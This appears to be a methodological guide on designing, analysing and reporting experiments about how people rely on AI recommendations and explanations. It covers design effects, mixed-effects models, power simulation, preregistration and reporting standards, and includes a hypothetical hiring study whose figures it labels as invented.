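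Researchers can compare several explanations with lay participants, then test the most promising one on professionals. Since professionals are hard to recruit, each can judge more cases, some with an explanation and some without. Researchers should also record how familiar participants are with AI, because even an expert doctor may know little about what a confidence score means. *On the Way to Improving Experimental Protocols to Evaluate Users' Trust* (Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux, 2021) recommends considering users' confidence in their own ability as well.

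### Real and simulated AI

In a *Wizard of Oz* study, researchers write the AI's output themselves instead of running a model. This lets them choose its accuracy, the errors it makes and the style of its explanations. They can also give half the participants a correct recommendation for a case and the other half a wrong one, so that any difference in behaviour comes from the advice. A real AI's mistakes may fall on cases that people find harder, so the difficulty of the cases could also explain the difference.

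However, invented errors may not resemble real ones. A lending model might repeatedly misjudge self-employed applicants, and loan officers could learn to notice this. If researchers placed the errors at random, there would be no such pattern to learn. Lai and colleagues warn that unrealistic simulations can make results less valid and harder to generalise.

Researchers can keep most of the control by running a real model in advance and selecting from its recorded recommendations and explanations. Recording is especially useful with language models, which can give different answers to the same question. Rong and colleagues recommend checking that explanations accurately describe the model before testing them on people. Otherwise, the study may measure only a placebo effect.

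### Practice, feedback and repeated use

Practice cases teach participants how the screen works, and feedback on those cases also teaches them how often the AI is right. Vereschak and colleagues advise researchers to control these first impressions, for example by stating the AI's accuracy. They also mention making the first few recommendations correct, but this could give participants too favourable a view of a poor AI.

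Feedback after every case can make an experiment unrealistic. A loan officer, for example, may wait months to learn whether a borrower repaid. If people won't get immediate feedback at work, it is better to give feedback only on the practice cases.

A single short session can also miss changes that come with experience. As participants in the study by von Felten and colleagues saw more cases, they became better at judging when to rely on the AI trained on balanced data. Researchers can test whether an explanation's effect grows or shrinks over the session, but only a study lasting weeks would show what happens when reading explanations becomes routine.

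### How much information the decisions contain

Suppose 600 people make 14 decisions each, for a total of 8,400. Some people tend to follow advice and others tend to reject it, so two decisions by the same person are more alike than two by different people. The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, measures this similarity on a scale from 0 (no more alike) to 1 (identical). For *m* decisions per person, the *design effect* shows how much the similarity reduces the information in the data:

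design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 13 × 0.1 = 2.3, and the 8,400 decisions are equivalent to 8,400 ÷ 2.3 ≈ 3,650 independent ones. Doubling the number of people would raise this to about 7,300, but doubling the decisions per person would raise it only to about 4,540.

The formula applies to between-subjects designs. In a within-subjects design, each person's general tendency to follow advice largely cancels out.

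### Why more participants cannot make up for few cases

The design effect does not account for uncertainty from the choice of cases. All 600 people judge the same 14 cases, and an explanation may help with some and do harm with others. A different set of 14 could have given a different average effect, however many people took part.

Suppose 300 people see explanations and 300 do not, and the effect on adherence varies between cases with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The 14 cases then contribute 10 ÷ √14 = 2.7 points to the standard error, the usual measure of an estimate's uncertainty. The table combines this with the uncertainty from the participants, assuming an adherence rate of about 50% and the same ρ of 0.1. (The total is the square root of the sum of the two squared figures.)

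| Design | From participants | From cases | Total standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 people, 14 cases | 1.7 | 2.7 | 3.1 points |
| 6,000 people, the same 14 cases | 0.5 | 2.7 | 2.7 points |
| 600 people, 56 cases in four sets of 14 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 2.1 points |

Using four sets of cases reduces the uncertainty more than recruiting ten times as many people, and no participant has to judge more than 14 cases. Each set must appear in both conditions so that differences in difficulty between the sets cancel out.

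Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) show in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* that when the number of cases is fixed, *statistical power*, the chance of detecting a real effect, generally levels off below 100% as participants are added. They cite a meta-analysis of one field in which studies averaged 80 participants but only 12 targets, the items that participants judge. They usually advise enlarging whichever sample is smaller, and dividing a larger pool of cases among participants if each response takes a lot of effort.

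In the online language experiments analysed in *Assessing effect sizes, variability, and power* (2024), power stayed well below 80% with 96 participants and 20 or 40 items, but reached about 80% with 80 participants and 90 items. These numbers do not apply directly to experiments with loans or biographies, because the effects and their variation between cases will differ.

For the same reason, repeating a study with new people but the same cases only partly tests its result. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends using new, comparable cases, and often more of them.

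### A model with participants and cases

A *mixed-effects model* estimates the effect of an explanation while allowing for differences between participants and between cases. Suppose each participant is either in the explanation group or in the control group, and the question is whether explanations improve discernment more for one group of applicants than for another. In the notation of the statistics program R, the model could be:

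```
followed ~ explanation * ai_correct * group
         + (1 + ai_correct * group | participant)
         + (1 + explanation | case)
```

The top line estimates how often people follow advice for each combination of explanation, correctness and applicant group. The middle line lets participants differ in how readily they follow advice and in how they respond to correct advice and to each applicant group. The bottom line lets cases differ in how often people follow the advice and in how much the explanation changes this. Without the bottom line, the analysis would treat the chosen cases as the only ones of interest, which could make the evidence look too strong.

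*Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) explains that treating cases this way only reflects that the researcher could have chosen others. It does not require a random sample from all possible cases. If the program cannot fit the full model, Judd and colleagues suggest removing complex terms that are likely to be zero, and researchers should state the order of removal in advance.

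Because adherence is a yes-or-no outcome, the model usually uses log-odds instead of percentages, and the two scales can lead to different conclusions. A rise from 50% to 60% is twice as large as a rise from 90% to 95% in percentage points, but smaller in log-odds (0.41 compared with 0.75). Researchers should decide beforehand which scale their claim is about. Percentage points are usually more relevant if the claim is about how many people receive a wrong decision.

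### Simulating power for an interaction

An *interaction* is a difference between effects, such as an explanation changing adherence to wrong advice more than adherence to correct advice. Detecting an interaction takes far more data than detecting a simple effect. If all combinations of factors contain equally many independent decisions, the standard error doubles with each factor added to the comparison, so detecting a three-way interaction takes 16 times as many decisions as detecting a simple effect of the same size in percentage points. Even if all 8,400 decisions were independent, a study would have an 80% chance of detecting a three-way interaction only if the interaction were at least about 12 percentage points.

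A formula is rarely accurate enough for such a design, so researchers simulate the experiment, following steps like those in the workshop notes *Power Analyses*:

1. Set out the design, including which participants see which cases.
2. Choose the smallest effect worth detecting. For instance, explanations might reduce adherence to wrong advice about group B by 10 points and change nothing else.
3. Generate artificial decisions with realistic variation between participants and cases.
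4. Fit the planned model and record whether it detects the interaction.
5. Repeat this 1,000 times. If the model detects the interaction 620 times, power is about 62%.

Repeating the simulation with no true effect shows whether the test gives too many false alarms. At the 5% level, it should give about 50 in 1,000 runs, and many more would mean that the model overstates certainty. Trying different numbers of participants and cases shows which increase is the cheaper way to gain power.

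The realistic variation in step 3 has to come from earlier data. A small pilot gives only a rough estimate, so the simulation should also cover less favourable values. When researchers have little more than a published test statistic, they can estimate power from it with a method by Murayama, Usami and Sakaki, though this method handles fewer designs than simulation. If researchers cannot afford the required sample, it is better to ask a simpler question than to run an underpowered study of a complex one. For example, they could test only whether explanations change the gap in mistaken refusals of creditworthy applicants.

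### One primary endpoint, fixed in advance

*Preregistration* means submitting a dated plan before collecting data. The plan should specify the hypotheses, measures, exclusions, sample size, statistical model and any rates used for reweighting. It should also name one primary endpoint, because with ten independent tests at the 5% level and no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

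The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so with ten tests, each result needs p < 0.005. Holm's method is less strict but gives the same protection. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% ÷ 10, the next smallest with 5% ÷ 9, and so on, stopping at the first one that fails. Researchers can apply either method to secondary endpoints and leave the primary one at 5%.

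Unplanned analyses are useful if the report labels them clearly. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations increased reliance without clearly changing accuracy. In an exploratory analysis, much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong, which may explain why accuracy didn't clearly change. A new study could preregister, as its primary endpoint, the difference in the explanations' effect on reliance between cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong.

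### Testing a claim of no effect

Suppose the estimated effect of explanations on accuracy is +0.5 points, with the 14-case design's standard error of 3.1 points. This result is far from significant, but the 90% confidence interval runs from −4.6 to +5.6 points, so the explanations could still be clearly harmful or clearly useful.

To claim that an explanation makes no practical difference, researchers need an equivalence test, with the margin set at the smallest difference that would matter to a user. If the margin is 3 points, the whole 90% confidence interval must lie between −3 and +3, which is equivalent to two one-sided tests at the 5% level. If the true effect is zero, a study needs a standard error of about 1 point to have an 80% chance of passing, and none of the three designs in the earlier table achieves that. Showing that an explanation has no meaningful effect can therefore take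 a larger study than showing that it has one.

Sample size also matters when a theory predicts no difference. Von Felten and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that, before seeing advice, participants would diagnose the diseases at rates that did not differ significantly, which would suggest that they were neglecting how common each disease is. With 46 participants, a non-significant result alone would be weak support for that prediction.

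### Why mediation analysis does not establish a causal path

Researchers often want to know whether an explanation changes decisions by changing a *mediator*, such as how fair people think the AI is. They commonly estimate the explanation's effect on perceived fairness and the association between perceived fairness and overriding the AI, then multiply the two. That association may have another cause, as in the occupation experiment.

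For example, suppose each condition has 100 people, half of them sceptical of AI. Sceptics override 50% of recommendations and the others override 30%, with or without an explanation. Without explanations, only the sceptics call the AI unfair, but with explanations, 30 of the other 50 people do too.

| | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| People who call the AI unfair | 50 | 80 |
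| Overrides by those who call it unfair | 50% | 42.5% |
| Overrides by those who call it fair | 30% | 30% |
| Overrides by everyone | 40% | 40% |

The explanation does not change whether anyone overrides the AI, but a standard mediation analysis of these figures would estimate that it raises overriding by about 5 points through perceived unfairness and lowers it by about 5 points in some other way. Both estimates are wrong because scepticism affects both the fairness ratings and the overrides. Asking about fairness before the decisions would not remove this problem. Researchers can measure scepticism beforehand and adjust for it, but they can never be sure that they have measured every trait that affects both.

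The same problem can affect RAIR and RSR, because participants make most of their initial decisions after seeing explanations of earlier cases. Von Felten and colleagues realised after preregistering their study that repeated use of the AI could change people's initial answers. If explanations teach participants to decide better on their own, the cases they still get wrong at first may be harder than those the control group gets wrong. A difference in RAIR would then partly reflect the difficulty of the cases. Comparing the groups' initial accuracy can reveal such learning. Comparing their final accuracy over all cases remains fair, because it doesn't select cases by what participants did.

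## What must a study report so that others can compare it?

Researchers can compare experiments that used different measures if they have the underlying decisions. For example, if one paper reports over-reliance and another reports RAIR, anyone with the decisions from both studies can calculate either measure for both. The published percentages alone are rarely enough to do this.

### One row for each decision

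Eleven facts about each decision are enough to calculate the common measures of reliance, decision quality and fairness. The example is from a hiring study.

| Field | Example | What researchers cannot do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | 017 | Allow for the similarity between one person's decisions |
| Case | 204 | Separate the explanation's effect from the choice of cases |
| Condition | Highlights | Estimate any effect of the explanation |
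| Group | B | Calculate any gap between groups |
| Ground truth | Qualified | Calculate accuracy, error rates or the four adherence and override cells |
| Recommendation | Reject | Tell adherence from overriding |
| Initial decision | Accept | Calculate RAIR, RSR or the switch fraction |
| Final decision | Accept | Calculate any outcome of the advice |
| Confidence | 70% | Test whether people are surer when they are right |
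| Time | 48 seconds | Check whether people had time to read the explanation |
| Order | 9th | Detect learning, fatigue or reactions to earlier AI errors |

A study can still be useful when some of this information is missing. For example, researchers can compare accuracy and error-rate gaps between conditions without the AI's recommendations. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends giving each participant one identifier across all files, because a faulty link between files could match one person's questionnaire with another person's decisions.

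How researchers code the fields also matters. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) uses a dataset that codes each answer as a number from −1 to 1. The sign shows whether the answer was right, and the size shows how confident the person was. Readers can't tell a wrongful rejection from a wrongful acceptance by this number alone, so a fairness study needs the true answer in a separate column.

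### A hiring study from question to analysis

Suppose an employer uses the AI from the earlier hiring example, which wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants in group A and 30% in group B. The employer wants to know whether highlighting the features behind each recommendation would help reviewers correct these rejections. A hypothetical study could answer this as follows.

| Item | What the researchers report |
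|---|---|
| Participants | 600 people who screen job applications at work, 200 in each condition |
| Conditions | No AI; recommendation alone; recommendation with highlights |
| Decision | Invite the applicant to an interview or reject the application |
| Ground truth | Whether the applicant passed a work test that all applicants took |
| Protocol | Two-stage, because the employer will make reviewers record a decision before they see the advice |
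| Cases | 320 past applications in ten sets of 32; each reviewer judges one set, and every set appears in every condition |
| Case mix | For each group: 6 correct and 2 wrong rejections, 6 correct and 2 wrong acceptances |
| Error costs | Reviewers lose 20 cents for each wrong final decision of either kind |
| Explanation | The three entries with the largest SHAP values, shaded yellow; the researchers publish every screen |
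| Instructions | "Half of these applicants are qualified. The software is right in three quarters of its rejections and three quarters of its acceptances." The researchers publish the full text |

The primary endpoint must measure whether the highlights help reviewers overturn wrong rejections rather than correct ones. It is the highlights' effect on the share of wrong rejections that reviewers overturn, minus their effect on the share of correct rejections that reviewers overturn, averaged over the two groups. The main comparison is between the two conditions with AI. The researchers estimate the effect with a model that allows for differences between participants and between cases, and report it in percentage points.

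The researchers state in advance what each result would mean. The results would support the claim that highlights help if reviewers overturn more wrong rejections and the endpoint's 95% confidence interval is entirely above zero. An interval entirely below 5 points, the smallest gain the employer cares about, would be evidence against a useful benefit. If the interval includes both zero and 5, the result is inconclusive.

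### The results on one page

Each condition with AI produces 3,200 decisions about each group. In the first four rows below, the first number is how many times the AI recommended rejection, and the second is how many times it recommended acceptance.

| | A, advice alone | A, with highlights | B, advice alone | B, with highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct adherence | 1,020 + 1,080 | 1,008 + 1,080 | 1,032 + 1,068 | 1,008 + 1,080 |
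| Detrimental override | 180 + 120 | 192 + 120 | 168 + 132 | 192 + 120 |
| Detrimental adherence | 240 + 280 | 200 + 280 | 260 + 272 | 204 + 280 |
| Corrective override | 160 + 120 | 200 + 120 | 140 + 128 | 196 + 120 |
| Only the AI right at first: switched to its answer | 300 of 600 | 288 of 600 | 300 of 600 | 288 of 600 |
| Only the reviewer right at first: kept own answer | 280 of 400 | 320 of 400 | 268 of 400 | 316 of 400 |

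In group A, highlights raised the share of wrong rejections overturned from 40% to 50%, and the share of correct rejections overturned from 15% to 16%, a net gain of 9 points. In group B, the shares rose from 35% to 49% and from 14% to 16%, a net gain of 12 points. The primary result is the average, 10.5 points, with an invented 95% confidence interval of 4 to 17, which supports the claim.

The study contains more AI errors than reviewers would see at work, so the researchers also reweight the results to the AI's normal error rates. At those rates, the AI rejects 30% of qualified applicants in B and accepts 70%. Reviewers with highlights followed 51% of the wrong rejections and overturned 10% of the correct acceptances, so they would reject 0.3 × 51% + 0.7 × 10% = 22.3% of qualified applicants in B.

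| Expected in normal use | AI alone | People alone | Advice alone | Advice with highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 70% ± 2 | 76.7% ± 2 | 77.5% ± 2 |
| Qualified applicants rejected, A | 10% | 26% ± 4 | 15.0% ± 3 | 14.0% ± 3 |
| Qualified applicants rejected, B | 30% | 32% ± 4 | 27.2% ± 3 | 22.3% ± 3 |
| **False-rejection gap (B − A)** | +20 | +6 ± 5 | +12.2 ± 4 | +8.3 ± 4 |
| Unqualified applicants accepted, A | 30% | 34% ± 4 | 31.5% ± 3 | 32.2% ± 3 |
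| Unqualified applicants accepted, B | 10% | 28% ± 4 | 19.4% ± 3 | 21.4% ± 3 |

(The ± figures are invented 95% margins. The AI's rates come from a large set of past applications, so their margins are negligible.)

This table prevents several misreadings of the primary result. Reviewers with highlights were still less accurate than the AI alone. The false-rejection gap was smallest when people worked without AI, but they rejected a larger share of qualified applicants in both groups. Highlights narrowed the gap by 3.9 points compared with advice alone, but if the margin of error for that change is ± 4.4, the study has not shown that highlights made outcomes more equal.

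An employer can also use the table to weigh the two kinds of error differently. For every 100 qualified and 100 unqualified applicants in each group, highlights would prevent about 5.9 wrongful rejections and add about 2.7 wrongful acceptances. They would therefore do more harm than good if a wrongful acceptance were more than about 2.2 times as bad as a wrongful rejection.

Without a placebo group, the study cannot show whether the content of the highlights mattered.

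### What can be converted

| Published data | What others can calculate from it |
|---|---|
| Counts in the four cells | Over- and under-reliance by final decision, agreement, sensitivity, and accuracy on two-option tasks |
| The same counts by group and recommendation | Error-rate and selection-rate gaps, results under other error costs or case mixes |
| Counts by who was right at first | RAIR, RSR and the switch fraction |
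| RAIR and RSR as percentages only | Not accuracy, which also depends on how often each kind of case occurred |
| Final decisions from a one-stage study | Only a range for RAIR and RSR, or estimated averages if another group decided without AI |
| Overall accuracy and adherence | No gap between groups |
| Ratings of trust or fairness | Neither reliance nor error rates |

In the hiring study, reviewers with advice alone followed 1,052 of 1,600 wrong recommendations, an over-reliance rate of 66%. With highlights, the rate was 60%, RAIR fell slightly from 50% to 48%, and RSR rose from 69% to 80%. Under the alternative definition, which divides by initial disagreements, over-reliance would be 13% with advice alone and 8% with highlights. Readers can check the rates under either definition against the same counts.

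The same final decisions from a one-stage version of the study would give only a range for RAIR, even if advice never drove anyone away from the recommended answer. With advice alone, reviewers followed 4,200 of 4,800 correct recommendations. RAIR would be 0% if they would have given all 4,200 answers without advice, and 4,200 ÷ 4,800 = 88% if they would have given none of them. By the same reasoning, RSR could be anywhere from 34% to 100%.

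Researchers cannot convert ratings into measures of behaviour, and even trust scores from two studies may not be comparable. Lai and colleagues found that researchers often wrote their own questionnaire items and, in many papers, did not make them available.

Studies can also calculate measures with the same name differently. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2021) capped the weight of advice at 5, although they note that researchers typically cap it at 1. Someone who shifts their estimate by five times the distance to the advice therefore counts as 5 in this study's average and as 1 in most others. If a study reports the original estimates, anyone can apply either cap.

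### Existing reporting standards

Medicine has the most developed reporting standards. *Frontier Lag* (2026) lists several, including CONSORT-AI for clinical trials, SPIRIT-AI for trial protocols, and DECIDE-AI for early evaluations of decision support. A completed DECIDE-AI checklist in *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) shows the detail required, such as the AI's version, its inputs and outputs, the setting, and who was eligible. Such a checklist helps readers find information, but completing every item does not guarantee that a paper gives counts others can reuse.

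The standards also don't fully cover how people and AI work together. According to *Defining and Categorising Human-AI Interactions in Clinical Trials* (2026), researchers have limited means of comparing features of these interactions across trials, such as whether the person or the AI contributes first. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) calls for standardised reporting of user studies of explanations. Lai and colleagues point to a checklist and reporting template by Sperrle and colleagues that cover hypotheses, procedure, tasks, data, participants and analysis.

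*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers 33 guidelines for experiments on how AI affects people. They ask for effect sizes in original units, confidence intervals, the number of people in each condition, and shared data and instructions. The paper also proposes a standard sentence for stating results. For the hiring study, it would read roughly as follows:

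> Over one session of 32 cases, adding highlights to an AI's recommendations raised the net correction of wrongful rejections among people who screen job applications. The estimated increase was 10.5 percentage points (95% CI 4 to 17), compared with recommendations alone. Applying this result to other explanations, other jobs or longer use requires more evidence.

The sentence makes it hard to leave out the comparison or exaggerate the scope. The guidelines are a proposal, and nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research. One of the stricter guidelines is a threshold of p < 0.005 for new causal claims, which would require larger samples.

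### Shared data and shared cases

Vodrahalli and colleagues published the answers that more than 1,100 online participants gave before and after receiving advice. The four tasks, each with 32 cases, were to identify the period of a painting, identify the city in a photograph, detect sarcasm in a comment, and judge whether a person earned at least $50,000. Because the data include initial decisions, researchers can calculate RAIR and RSR from them, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced two years later.

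Other researchers have used data from these tasks for new purposes. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022) fits a model of how people respond to advice. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* uses more than 30,000 recorded interactions to simulate people's responses and test ways of advising them. The second paper's full analysis needed separate examples for building the simulation and testing the results, and only the painting and sarcasm tasks had enough data for this.

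The dataset is less useful for studying explanations or fairness. Participants were told that the advice came from either an AI or other people, but in both cases it was based on the average answer of about 50 people, so there was no model to explain. The income task balances race and gender, but only four of the people who earned at least $50,000 were Black, which is too few for a reliable error rate.

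A shared bank of cases, each with its ground truth, recommendation and several explanations, would let teams test different explanations on the same cases. The bank should be large enough for each team to draw its own random sample, so that results do not all depend on the same few cases. Popular tasks can also become dated. For example, Lai and colleagues describe the $50,000 threshold in a widely used income dataset as outdated and somewhat arbitrary.

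Researchers can draw cases from the same source and still ask participants different questions. Lai and colleagues found that some researchers studying re-offending asked about any new arrest within two years, some asked only about arrests for violent crime, and others asked about re-offending with no time limit. The base rate and the correct answers can differ between these versions, so researchers need to publish the exact wording of the question.

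### Common measures without fixing them too early

Common measures like those Raees and Papangelis propose would make results easier to combine. They would also make it harder for researchers to pick whichever definition of over-reliance gives the best result. Lai and colleagues support common measures too, but warn that the choice of measures reflects values and can shape what researchers pay attention to. For example, if accuracy and over-reliance were the only required measures, researchers could fail to notice that an explanation shifted wrongful rejections from one group to another.

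A sensible compromise is to standardise the record of decisions before standardising the measures. Researchers could report a small common set of data, such as the four cells for each group, and add whatever suits their question. Others can then apply better measures to old studies as they are invented, as they can now with RAIR.

Even this record suits only tasks where each case has a correct answer and people either follow or override the recommendation. Raees and Papangelis note that the output of generative AI often has no single correct answer. If a reviewer asks a language model to assess an applicant and then rewrites half of the assessment, neither "adhered" nor "overrode" describes the result well. For such tasks, researchers would need to keep the model's draft, the reviewer's edits and the final text, because there is no agreed way yet to reduce them to counts.
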